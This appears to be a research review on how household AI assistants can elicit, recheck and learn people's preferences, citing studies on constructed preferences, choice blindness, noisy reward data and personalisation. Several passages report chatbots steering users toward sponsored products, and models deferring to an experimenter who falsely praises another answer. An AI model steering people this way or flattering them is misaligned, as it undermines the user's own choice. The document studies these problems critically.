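Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turn this idea into a model, COPREF (co-constructed preferences). It keeps a list of the features on which the person has formed a preference so far. The list starts short and grows when the assistant gives the right kind of help. The three types of feature in COPREF come from economics.

| Type of feature | Household case | What lets the person form a preference |
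|---|---|---|
| Search | Where the bin goes | A question, though examples or an explanation also work |
| Experience | How a table setting should look | Examples |
| Credence | Which cleaner to use on a stone worktop | An explanation |

Suppose an assistant asks a new user where the bin goes, how to set the table, and which cleaner to use on the marble around the tap. The user says the bin goes under the sink but has no answer to the other two questions. Pictures of a few table settings might show them that they dislike folded napkins. To choose a cleaner, they need to know something pictures of the products wouldn't show, which is that acidic cleaners can dull marble, while gentler ones are worse at removing limescale. They can then say whether they care more about protecting the polish or removing the marks.

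The type depends on the person as well as the feature. A stonemason, for example, could answer the question about cleaners immediately. An assistant can also sometimes skip the explanation. If the worktop has no limescale, the mild cleaner does everything the person could want, so explaining would only take up their time.

Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features, such as neckline, material and price. They could state a preference, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or say "I don't care". Everyone asked for help at least once; 44% asked for both examples and explanations, and 56% asked for only one of the two. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples they had requested, and in 75% after an explanation.

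These figures are encouraging, but "stated a preference" meant only that the person typed something into a box, and nobody checked whether they would say the same thing later. No comparison group got the same question twice without help, so we don't know how many people would have typed something anyway. The scoring was also inconsistent, because "I don't care" counted as a settled preference before any help, but only a written answer counted as success afterwards. Some people counted as failures may have looked at five shoulder styles and found that they didn't mind which one they got, and an assistant needs to know that.

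The participants were mostly under 30, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth. Sweaters are also fairly familiar, and people may need more explanations when choosing a worktop or an unfamiliar appliance.

### How well current assistants help

Saracay and colleagues also built a test called COSHOP, in which an assistant helps simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each of the 300 shoppers has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The assistant can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, search the catalogue and recommend five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by that point. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target. The table shows the success rate as a percentage.

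| | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 |

No model scored above 56% in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 27.6% with shoppers who had to form their preferences, compared with 94.3% when it received the full list of preferences at the start.

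Part of that fall comes from having to ask at all, since five turns is a short conversation. GPT-5.2's results help separate this cause from shoppers' difficulty in answering. It averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

Saracay and colleagues identify two kinds of failure. In the first, the assistant finds the right item but describes it badly, leaving out or inventing features, so the shopper can't recognise it. In the second, the shopper hasn't formed enough preferences to tell the options apart. For example, a shopper with no view on shoulders has to guess between two sweaters that differ only in shoulder style. For clothes, GPT-5.2 put the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. Missing preferences also make the search harder, because the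 assistant doesn't know what to look for.

The models typically gave no explanations, even though their instructions summarised the theory. They showed examples, but often described them using features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said. GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker model, did better on average, probably because it used all five turns and helped shoppers form more preferences. Newer models may behave differently.

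COSHOP probably makes the problem look worse than it is. It used each customer's purchase history to decide what help they would need. Every simulated clothes shopper for whom waterproofing mattered had to see examples before they could say whether they wanted it, and every book shopper needed an explanation before having a view on the author. Most real people could answer both questions straight away. The software that interpreted the assistants' questions also identified them correctly only 74% of the time, so a good question might have gone unanswered.

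### Preferences that fade

In COPREF, a preference never changes once the person has formed it. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and there is direct evidence against it. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated job features, such as a long commute or a private office, and then chose between two imaginary offers. One had better pay and longer holidays, and the other had a shorter commute and a private office.

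By the time the students had decided, their ratings had moved in favour of the job they picked. Those who chose the better-paid job, for example, minded the cubicle less. A week later, the desirability ratings no longer differed significantly from the initial ones. In a second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift disappeared within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups.

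Importance ratings recovered less fully. On a scale from 0 to 8, students' average rating for the features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 and was still only 4.8 a week later. With 28 participants, the study could also have missed a lasting shift. The shifts mostly strengthened people's existing leanings and did not reverse them.

Simon and colleagues expect changes in preference to last longer when the features are new to the person or when the person keeps returning to the decision. Someone who chooses open shelves, for example, will see them every day. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites other reports, in which constructed preferences lasted anywhere from minutes to years.

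An assistant should therefore be careful about turning a fresh choice into a general rule. If someone picks a layout with open shelves, the assistant can put up the shelves in that room, but it shouldn't conclude that the person now values open storage everywhere. Some of their enthusiasm for open shelves may have helped them decide and then worn off.

### When help becomes steering

An assistant that helps someone form a preference can also push them towards a particular one. It chooses which table settings to show and how to describe the cleaners, and a person with no view of their own has little basis for resisting that influence. COSHOP can't detect this problem because its shoppers always form the preference that matches their target, even if the assistant's explanation is misleading.

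Real shoppers are easier to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly labelled one product in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored product about 20% of the time. After talking to a chatbot that promoted the sponsored products, more than half of the participants picked one, even when they knew beforehand that it would promote certain products. Participants could later keep their product or take cash. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs at about the same rate as those it had not tried to persuade. They seem to have wanted what they chose, which makes this kind of steering hard to detect.

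Attempts to influence people are also common in ordinary use. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants went along with the system's steering in 18.3% of conversation turns and resisted it in 24.6%. The other turns contained no attempt to steer them. This measure appears to include routine recommendations, many of them presumably requested, so it is weak evidence of how often the influence was unwelcome.

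An assistant can take over a user's decision without anyone intending it to. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested 20 situations where a user faced a choice and counted how often assistants told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. With a neutral memory of the user, this happened in at most 3% of answers. When the memory included a preference for short answers, the rate rose to 3–38%, depending on the model. Someone who once asked for shorter recipes might later be told to use the mild cleaner, with no mention of how well it removes limescale.

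### Telling informing from steering

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, distinguish between helping someone decide well and steering them to a result chosen in advance. They also argue that building a preference on the spot is not irrational. People who know little about their options look for clues in how someone presents them, and those clues are often informative but can also be wrong.

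Comparing examples can help people form a preference. In one experiment, students suggested salaries for programmers who used an invented language. One candidate had better grades but had written only 10 programs in it, and the other had written 70. The candidate with better grades got higher offers when each student saw only one candidate, but the more experienced one got higher offers when students saw both. Without a second candidate for comparison, students couldn't tell how many programs was a lot.

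Similarly, if four of the five pictures of table settings show cloth napkins and candles, a person may conclude that this is how people normally set a table, and that they should too. McKenzie and colleagues recommend examples that represent the real range of options, along with explicit facts such as an average. This is sensible, but what most people do isn't always a fair guide to what one person might like. For matters of taste, an assistant could show a few very different settings, including a plain one, and say which is most common.

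People also draw conclusions from how something is described. They are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so listeners reasonably take the phrase as a hint that it was. An assistant that says a stone cleaner "removes 80% of marks" may suggest that 80% is a good result. The assistant would be clearer if it also said how much the alternatives remove and what they do to the stone.

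The person should also be able to say that they have no preference or haven't formed one yet. McKenzie and colleagues report that a third of one group of students were unsure whether they were willing to be organ donors, so having no settled view is common even on serious matters. The assistant can choose freely if the person answers "I don't mind", but has a reason to choose something easy to reverse if they answer "I haven't decided". None of these studies tested whether offering such answers reduces steering, but a person who can't give them has to invent a preference or accept the assistant's.

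Asking again later can reveal preferences that lasted only as long as the conversation, including shifts in individuals that the GATE study could have missed because it compared group averages. Results from Simon and colleagues suggest waiting at least a day, and preferably a week, because some shifts take longer than 15 minutes to fade. The assistant should ask in neutral words, without repeating its earlier arguments. For something permanent, such as drilling holes for shelves, it should ask again before the work starts.

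A recheck has two weaknesses. A person whose first answer was true may still change it because they learned something from living with the result. A recheck can also miss steering. The shoppers who kept their sponsored products would probably have passed one, and people sometimes defend a choice they never made.

### Saying nothing also has an effect

An assistant that tries to let people make up their own minds still has to choose something to clean the worktop with. If it uses the same spray every week without comment, the person may assume that the spray is suitable.

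There is evidence that people take a default as a sign of what the person who set it favours. In a study by McKenzie and colleagues, participants were more likely to think that policymakers favoured organ donation when the policymakers had made it the default than when people had to sign up for it. They were often right, because people who favoured donation were much more likely to make it the default themselves.

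Doctors face the same problem. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create those preferences. MacLean concludes that the doctor should do more than present the facts, and should help deliberately but without dominating the patient. He offers no simple rules for doing this, but says it takes more conversation than the usual consent process.

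This is a good reply to the view that silence is neutral, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. McKenzie and colleagues favour open messages over hidden nudges, partly because people can reject an influence they can see. But openness isn't always enough. With the sponsored products, most people followed the chatbot's recommendations even after a warning. A household assistant should therefore not earn money from its recommendations to people who are still making up their minds.

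The assistant could use the mild cleaner on the stone worktop the first time, because that does the least damage if the person turns out to disagree. It could then tell the person that it used the mild cleaner, which leaves some limescale, and ask a week later whether the marks bother them.

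## Checking whether people give the same answer again

Suppose someone chose the mild cleaner last week but picks the strong one today, when shown the same two bottles for the same worktop. The person may have changed their mind, never had much of a preference, or reacted to something in the way the assistant asked. With only one answer, the assistant can't tell which of these happened, and most systems that learn from people's choices ask each question only once.

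### Four ways to ask again

The simplest check is to repeat the question later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. In each pair, one answer was written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The other 24 weren't necessarily reversals, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch.

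If someone answers a repeated question differently, the mismatch shows that their answer is unstable but not why. A match can also mislead if the person only remembers what they said the first time. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend asking at least 20 other questions before repeating one, and preferably repeating it in a different session. With ratings, a small difference need not count as a mismatch. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts again on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating in only 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, but were never more than one point off.

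The next check is to ask the same question in different words. "Should I clear the counter?" and "Would you like the counter clear?" should get the same answer, while "Should I clear and wipe the counter?" is a different question. If the answer changes with the wording, the person may be constructing a preference from cues in the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues had 100 people rate how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers judged the requests in three pairs to be equivalent apart from the wording. Across these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. For a pair about finding security flaws in software, 22% of people moved by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were almost equal (48 and 49),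 so comparing averages would have hidden these changes. However, nobody rated an identical request twice, and some of these people might have changed their rating even with the same wording.

Swapping the order of the options tests whether their position affects people's choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason.

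Measuring the effect of position requires repeating some questions with the options swapped and others with the options in their original positions. *Robots in the City* (2026) did this with two AI models that chose between pictures. The models repeated their choice 81% to 82% of the time when the pictures stayed in place and 74% to 75% of the time when the pictures changed sides. Swapping the pictures therefore added about seven percentage points of inconsistency to the 18 or 19 that occurred without it. The same design would work with people.

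Finally, the assistant can offer the "no preference" answer recommended earlier. If many people choose it, a forced choice would have recorded guesses as preferences. In the chatbot comparisons, people chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 usable judgments. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across people, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The study treats this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. This worry is reasonable when there is a shared standard, but someone who disagrees with the group about their own kitchen isn't making a mistake.

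### How inconsistency limits prediction

Suppose a person repeats the same choice 85% of the time. It may seem that no predictor could be right more than 85% of the time, but the limit is somewhat higher. Let q be the probability that the person gives their usual answer on any one occasion. Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.85

This gives a q of about 0.92. The best possible predictor always predicts the usual answer, so it is right about 92% of the time.

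The calculation assumes that every answer has the same chance of departing from the person's usual one, and that departures are independent. The first assumption is rarely true. Suppose the person always gives the same answer to 70% of the questions and picks at random between two options for the rest. They still repeat themselves 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time, but the best predictor is now right only 85% of the time. If departures are independent, the ceiling is between 85% and 92%, so the calculation gives the most optimistic estimate.

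The ceiling can be higher than 92% if the departures have a predictable cause. After someone switches permanently from the mild cleaner to the strong one, their answers are easy to predict, even though they never match the old ones. A system can also easily predict someone who always picks the picture on the left, if it knows which picture is on the left. The calculated ceiling is too high when people repeat answers from memory, because they then seem more consistent than they are.

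In the chatbot comparison study, the best model predicted 72.8% of the choices that people had marked "much better". People repeated such choices 74% of the time, which suggests a ceiling of roughly 85% on prediction accuracy. But that repeat rate comes from only 46 comparisons. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%, which would put the ceiling between 72% and 91%. The model may therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it.

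Inconsistent answers limit how accurately an assistant can predict a person's next answer, but it can learn their usual answer more accurately by asking several times. With q at 0.92, the majority of three separate answers matches the person's usual answer 98% of the time. Asking three times is too much for a mug but may be worthwhile before drilling holes for a shelf.

### Changed minds and noise

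The best evidence on repeated choices comes from medicine. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. People took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, with 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time.

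Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced. People who weighed more features also changed their answers more often.

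Those percentages count how often people depart from their usual answer, not how often two of their answers differ. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The "usual" answer is whichever one the person gave more often, so someone who tossed a coin for each of six showings of a case would seem to depart from it only about 34% of the time on average, not 50%. A 20% rate is therefore more than half of what random answering would produce.

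An earlier study of the same kind, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. Its 82 participants answered questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everybody agreed on the case, and 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. After each choice, participants could confirm it or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks probably explain few of the changed answers.

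Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow some changes in people's answers and ignore others. The system should adopt the new view of someone who decides after reflection that dependants matter more, but treat a change caused by tiredness as noise.

To look for the difference, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then compared the predictions of these models on 10,000 new pairs of patients. If a person merely wavers on close calls, the models from different sessions should still mostly agree. If the person has started to weigh the patients differently, the models should disagree. The researchers divided people at the median on each measure:

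| | Models from different sessions mostly agree | Models from different sessions often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to repeated cases more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers to repeated cases less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people in the lower left considered many features throughout and hardly changed how they used them, so their inconsistency looks like noise. The 153 in the lower right greatly changed how much importance they gave to different features. Both groups with more stable answers came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and taken shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

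It is also hard to separate noise from real change with this method. Each model estimates the importance of eight features from 60 answers, so a person who answers erratically will produce models that differ even if their views never change. Some of the 153 people may have answered this way. But models from distant sessions differed more than models from neighbouring ones, which noise alone wouldn't cause. This suggests some real change, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

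Both kinds of inconsistency make a person hard to predict. When the researchers trained neural networks on each person's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group of 153 than for the group of 147. For the 153, errors also tended to increase with time after training.

A household assistant should average a person's answers if the differences are noise, and rely on the recent ones if the person has changed their mind. The order of the answers helps distinguish these cases. Three evenings with the mugs on the shelf followed by three with them in the cupboard suggests a decision, while a mixed sequence suggests indifference. But if three of each came in random order, they would still show a single clean switch 10% of the time, so the assistant should ask whether the move is permanent.

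A change in preferences is easier to recognise when many people's answers shift in the same direction. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) asked blind people who were using a robot guide the same questions each week for three weeks. They came to prefer that the robot, rather than they themselves, ask other people to move or help. Random inconsistency would have moved some people's answers up and others down, so growing familiarity with the robot is a more likely explanation.

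### Choices that people don't recognise

Research on choice blindness suggests that showing people what an assistant thinks they chose is a poor way to check its records. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another.

Wu had 50 people each judge 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. In 91% of these 200 swaps, people wrote their justification without mentioning that anything was wrong, and 39 of the 50 never mentioned a problem in any of their swaps. One person had chosen an explanation that linked Lucifer with the planet Venus. They then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for being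 "specific and accurate".

The experiment doesn't prove that people had no real preference in the first place. The page displayed only one answer, so people had to remember a text they had just read for the first time. They could have chosen carefully and then forgotten which text was which. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification fitted the person's original choice, so some trace of that choice remained. In 21% it fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit either. Some people may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine described it in a questionnaire afterwards but hadn't mentioned it in any of their justifications.

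Wu did not test whether the original choices were stable. That would have required showing people both answers again and asking them to choose, which Wu lists as future work. The experiment does show that a person's agreement with a record of their choice, even when they give reasons for it, is weak evidence that the record is right. If an assistant has mistakenly noted that someone likes open shelves, asking "You prefer open shelves, don't you?" may get a yes and a plausible explanation. Wu also cites work in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, so the mistake could become a real preference. The assistant would do better to show both layouts again without saying which one the person picked before.

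Language models have a different weakness, which matters because many household studies use them as simulated users. Wu tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Nine almost always objected when the experimenter calmly attributed to them a choice they had not made. But when the experimenter said the answer they had not chosen was much better, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Newer models may give in less often.

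### What wrong records do to a learned reward

Wu also tested how wrong records affect a system that learns from them. Wu took 160,800 choices between chatbot answers and swapped the winner and the loser in a chosen share of pairs. Wu then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on the altered data and tested how well they predicted 8,552 unaltered choices.

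Swapping 10% of the choices lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by only 4.5. The average gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the choices were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

Suppose a person picks kitchen A over kitchen B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 2.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. If a fifth of the records are wrong, A appears to win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the gap falls to about 1.05. A still ranks above B, so the ranking is just as accurate, but the preference looks less than half as strong. More data won't correct this, because A's recorded win rate will still approach 74%.

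An assistant that only has to choose between A and B can tolerate a weaker signal, but one that has to decide whether the preference justifies asking a question, or outweighs some other wish, may conclude that the person hardly cares. The weaker signal also mattered when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers. The more choices Wu had swapped, the smaller the improvement over a random pick, and with half of them swapped, the improvement disappeared. The models' scores for their picks still kept rising, so an assistant can't use its own score for a kitchen to check whether it has understood the person.

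Which records are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls, the signal almost vanished, and the smaller model reversed 40% of its verdicts. Swapping the 30% with the clearest winners did much less damage. People are least consistent about close calls, so real errors are probably concentrated in those pairs, where they do the most harm.

The repeat test with chatbot answers is a better guide to how many records are wrong in ordinary use. The swapped justifications can't be used to estimate this, because the swap happened after people had chosen. If people repeat 68% of their choices, the formula for the ceiling implies that about 20% of single answers differ from the person's usual answer. That is similar to the error rates that halved the signal, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wu added errors to data that already contained some.

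### Answers that aren't preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference at all before trying to learn from it. They distinguish four kinds of response, illustrated here with invented kitchen examples.

| Kind of response | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | Picks one of two near-identical ways to fold a tea towel | Ignore it or give it little weight |
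| Constructed preference: the answer depends on what the question brings to mind | Wants open shelves when asked about convenience, and cupboards when asked about dust | Improve the question and treat the answer as provisional |
| Measurement artefact: the procedure went wrong | Taps a picture without looking at it properly | Fix the procedure |
| Genuine preference: the answer reflects a real taste or value | Always wants the kettle by the window | Learn from it |

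They applied this scheme to 44 cases from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, one person had given the same answer two ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. One person had rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

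We can't tell from these numbers how common each kind is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also relied heavily on subject matter to classify them, calling every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you a non-attitude because they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about it. That seems right for "Hello", but the same assumption would be risky in a kitchen, where people can care a lot about things that seem trivial to others, such as how to fold a tea towel.

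In their data, leaving out the more inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also rated harm about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were only random noise, it shouldn't shift ratings in one direction like this.

But nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice, so "inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. The researchers measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones might count as inconsistent, while someone who rates everything on a theme near 100 would look very consistent.

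The reversals also depend on small panels. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated groups of five people, and the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only on the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only on the less consistent half. This shows that the choice of people matters, but not that the more consistent people are right, and the researchers leave open whether removing the others would produce a better model. In a shared kitchen, an assistant that discounted inconsistent answers would favor whoever has the firmest opinions.

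Consistency can also hide a misunderstanding. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will give stable answers, but to different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such answers pass every repeat test. For example, an assistant may ask whether someone wants "clear counters", meaning no clutter, while the person thinks it means putting away the kettle too, which they want left out. They will say no today and next week, whatever the order of the options, and each answer will strengthen the assistant's mistaken conclusion that they like clutter. The assistant would find the mistake only by asking what they mean by "clear" or showing them a picture of a tidy counter with a kettle on it.

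### Repeat tests at home

Most of these results concern chatbot text or medical priorities, and none comes from a household task. People usually know their own kitchens far better than an unfamiliar paragraph or an imaginary patient, so their answers about household tasks should be more stable. But they may also care less about a mug than about who gets a kidney, and answer more carelessly. Settling this would take studies that ask people the same household question again after a delay, and published ones are hard to find.

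A few studies come close to testing whether people give the same answer again. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) asked people how much they would like a robot to do various household activities for them. It repeated four questions in every survey, but to check attention rather than to measure how stable people's wishes were. In a pilot, answers did not differ significantly between questions that mentioned a "robot", an "assistant" or "automation". This is mildly reassuring about wording, but the pilot compared only averages.

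In *My House, My Rules* (2021), 75 people tidied several simulated scenes but submitted only one arrangement of each. Fashae and colleagues had people arrange each room twice, starting from someone else's layout the second time, so any difference between the two arrangements could be due to the starting point.

The table-setting study with 199 people in *DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a repeat test. People set five different tables. After each one, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it was their preferred arrangement, then rated a version in which the program had moved things around. After the smallest shifts, about 73% rated the new version almost as highly as their own. After larger ones, only 20% to 33% did. People evidently notice small changes, but nobody rated an unchanged table twice, so some of the lower ratings may be ordinary inconsistency.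 The repair test described earlier, in which people restored their own disturbed setting, is closer to a true repeat, but it took place in the same session, when they could still remember what they had done.

A proper test would have people arrange their own kitchen, or choose between pictures of it, and repeat the task a week or two later with the options in a new order. Some questions should stay the same and others should change only in wording, so that researchers can separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. When someone's answer changes, the researchers should ask why.

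An individual assistant can't easily run such a test on its owner. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated questions to estimate one person's consistency, which is more questions than a household might tolerate in total. Even with 15 repeats, the estimate for someone who truly gives the same answer 85% of the time has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

An assistant can observe many repeated choices without asking, because people put the same mugs away every evening. If a mug goes back to the same cupboard on 17 evenings out of 20, the assistant has learned the usual place and roughly how firm the habit is. It should leave out evenings when the cupboard was full or a guest did the washing-up.

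## Checking whether elicited preferences predict later choices

A person can say every week that they want clear counters and still leave the toaster out every day. Their answer is stable, but an assistant that relied on it would annoy them by repeatedly putting the toaster away. To check for this, researchers let an assistant learn from some of a person's choices, then count how many of the held-out choices it predicts correctly.

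### What to compare the score with

Suppose an assistant sees where someone keeps 20 things, then predicts which of five places they use for each of ten others. It gets 70% right, while random guessing would get 20%. But if a program that puts each thing where most people would put it gets 66%, learning about this person has added only four percentage points. This program is a pooled baseline, because it learns from many people's choices and uses no data about this person.

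The measured benefit of personalisation can depend heavily on the baseline. In *My House, My Rules*, a program called NeatNet arranged a dining table and an office desk for eight test users, who rated the results from 0 to 10. Its layouts averaged 9.0. A different program, which had learned typical arrangements from other people and used no personal information, averaged 7.4, a difference of 1.6 points. When the researchers removed the information about the user from NeatNet, it averaged 3.1, a difference of almost six points. The first comparison is a better measure of the benefit, because NeatNet was built to rely on information about the user and the other program was trained to work without it.

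NeatNet already had each user's arrangement of the same scene, so even the 1.6 points don't show that it could predict anything new. Copying that arrangement scored 8.9.

The two programs should also be equally capable. If the personalised one runs on a newer language model, some of its advantage will come from the model. We shouldn't expect either program to predict 100% of choices, since people don't always repeat their own choices.

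### What 1,396 people rewarded in chatbot answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, ran this kind of test on PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier. They used 29,347 responses from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people. Participants first said how important seven qualities, such as creativity and factual accuracy, were to them. They then held a median of six conversations each. In every conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

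Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they valued depended on how Chen and colleagues measured those qualities. They first used simple text measures, scoring creativity by how varied the vocabulary was and factual accuracy by counting numbers and capitalised words. People who prioritised a quality gave hardly any extra weight to its text measure.

The result was different when the researchers looked at each model's reputation among other participants. People who prioritised creativity, for example, tended to favour models that others had found creative, though the effect was small. When someone's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight on a model's reputation for that quality was 0.93 rating points higher on average, compared with 0.08 for the text measure.

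Length was the text feature most closely linked to ratings, though the survey had never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for other features and the model that wrote it. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities among the seven general qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave length.

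A set of rules identified the comments by searching the text for such requests. The rules missed about four in five, so the study provides little evidence about people who hinted that an answer was too long. It also doesn't show that asking everyone about length would work as well as using comments from people who cared enough to bring it up. Still, it suggests that a household assistant may learn more from "leave the kettle out" than from "practicality matters to me".

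### How much personal information helped

A link between comments and ratings doesn't guarantee better predictions, so Chen and colleagues predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher in conversations the program hadn't seen. Their pooled baseline was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added information about the person, or replaced the baseline with a more flexible pooled model.

| What they changed | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
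|---|---|
| Added the person's comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Added which models the person had liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Added the person's own description of what they want from an AI | +0.06 |
| Added weights on text features learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Added stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Added demographics and experience with chatbots | −0.55 |
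| Used a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means about one more correct prediction in every 770. The researchers tried 12 ways of adding information, and the comments were the only personal information whose 95% interval lay above zero (0.02 to 0.24). If the tests were independent and none of the additions helped, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one interval would lie above zero.

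Switching to the better pooled model produced over eight times the gain of adding the best personal information. A study that compared a personalised system using the better model with a baseline using the worse one could easily have credited personalisation with most of the improvement.

### Why the gain was so small

One explanation is that people don't know what drives their own ratings. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for this in general, but it can't be the full explanation here, because stated priorities did match the models' reputations.

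Another explanation is that the text measures missed what people meant. For instance, the safety measure counted cautionary phrases and had almost no relation to how safe people found an answer. This mismatch probably explains much of the difference between the two tests of stated priorities. Similarly, counting the objects on a kitchen counter could fail to capture what someone means by "tidy".

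The match with reputations might also reflect general quality, since models that people found creative usually seemed helpful and accurate too. When Chen and colleagues removed this shared component, the effect fell from 0.93 to 0.29. Pairing each priority with a reputation for a different quality gave an average effect of about zero. People therefore seem to have responded at least partly to the particular quality they named.

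People's preferences also depend on the request. Length mattered more when the topic was controversial or the person had written a long message. One fixed weight for each person would not capture this.

The most important explanation for an assistant is that six conversations may be too few. The researchers found lasting differences between people. On their scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. But when the researchers estimated the weights separately from each half of a person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

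To interpret this, they created artificial data in which people differed by exactly the estimated amounts. The halves still hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.04 for length. So we should expect a low correlation from such short histories, even when the differences are real. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, each person would need roughly 65 conversations before half the variation in the estimated weights on length reflected real differences.

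The small gain therefore doesn't show that everyone wants the same thing from a chatbot. A household assistant may also collect evidence faster. It could see the same person put away the same mugs 65 times in about two months, whereas PRISM's participants changed subjects between conversations.

### The same people two years later

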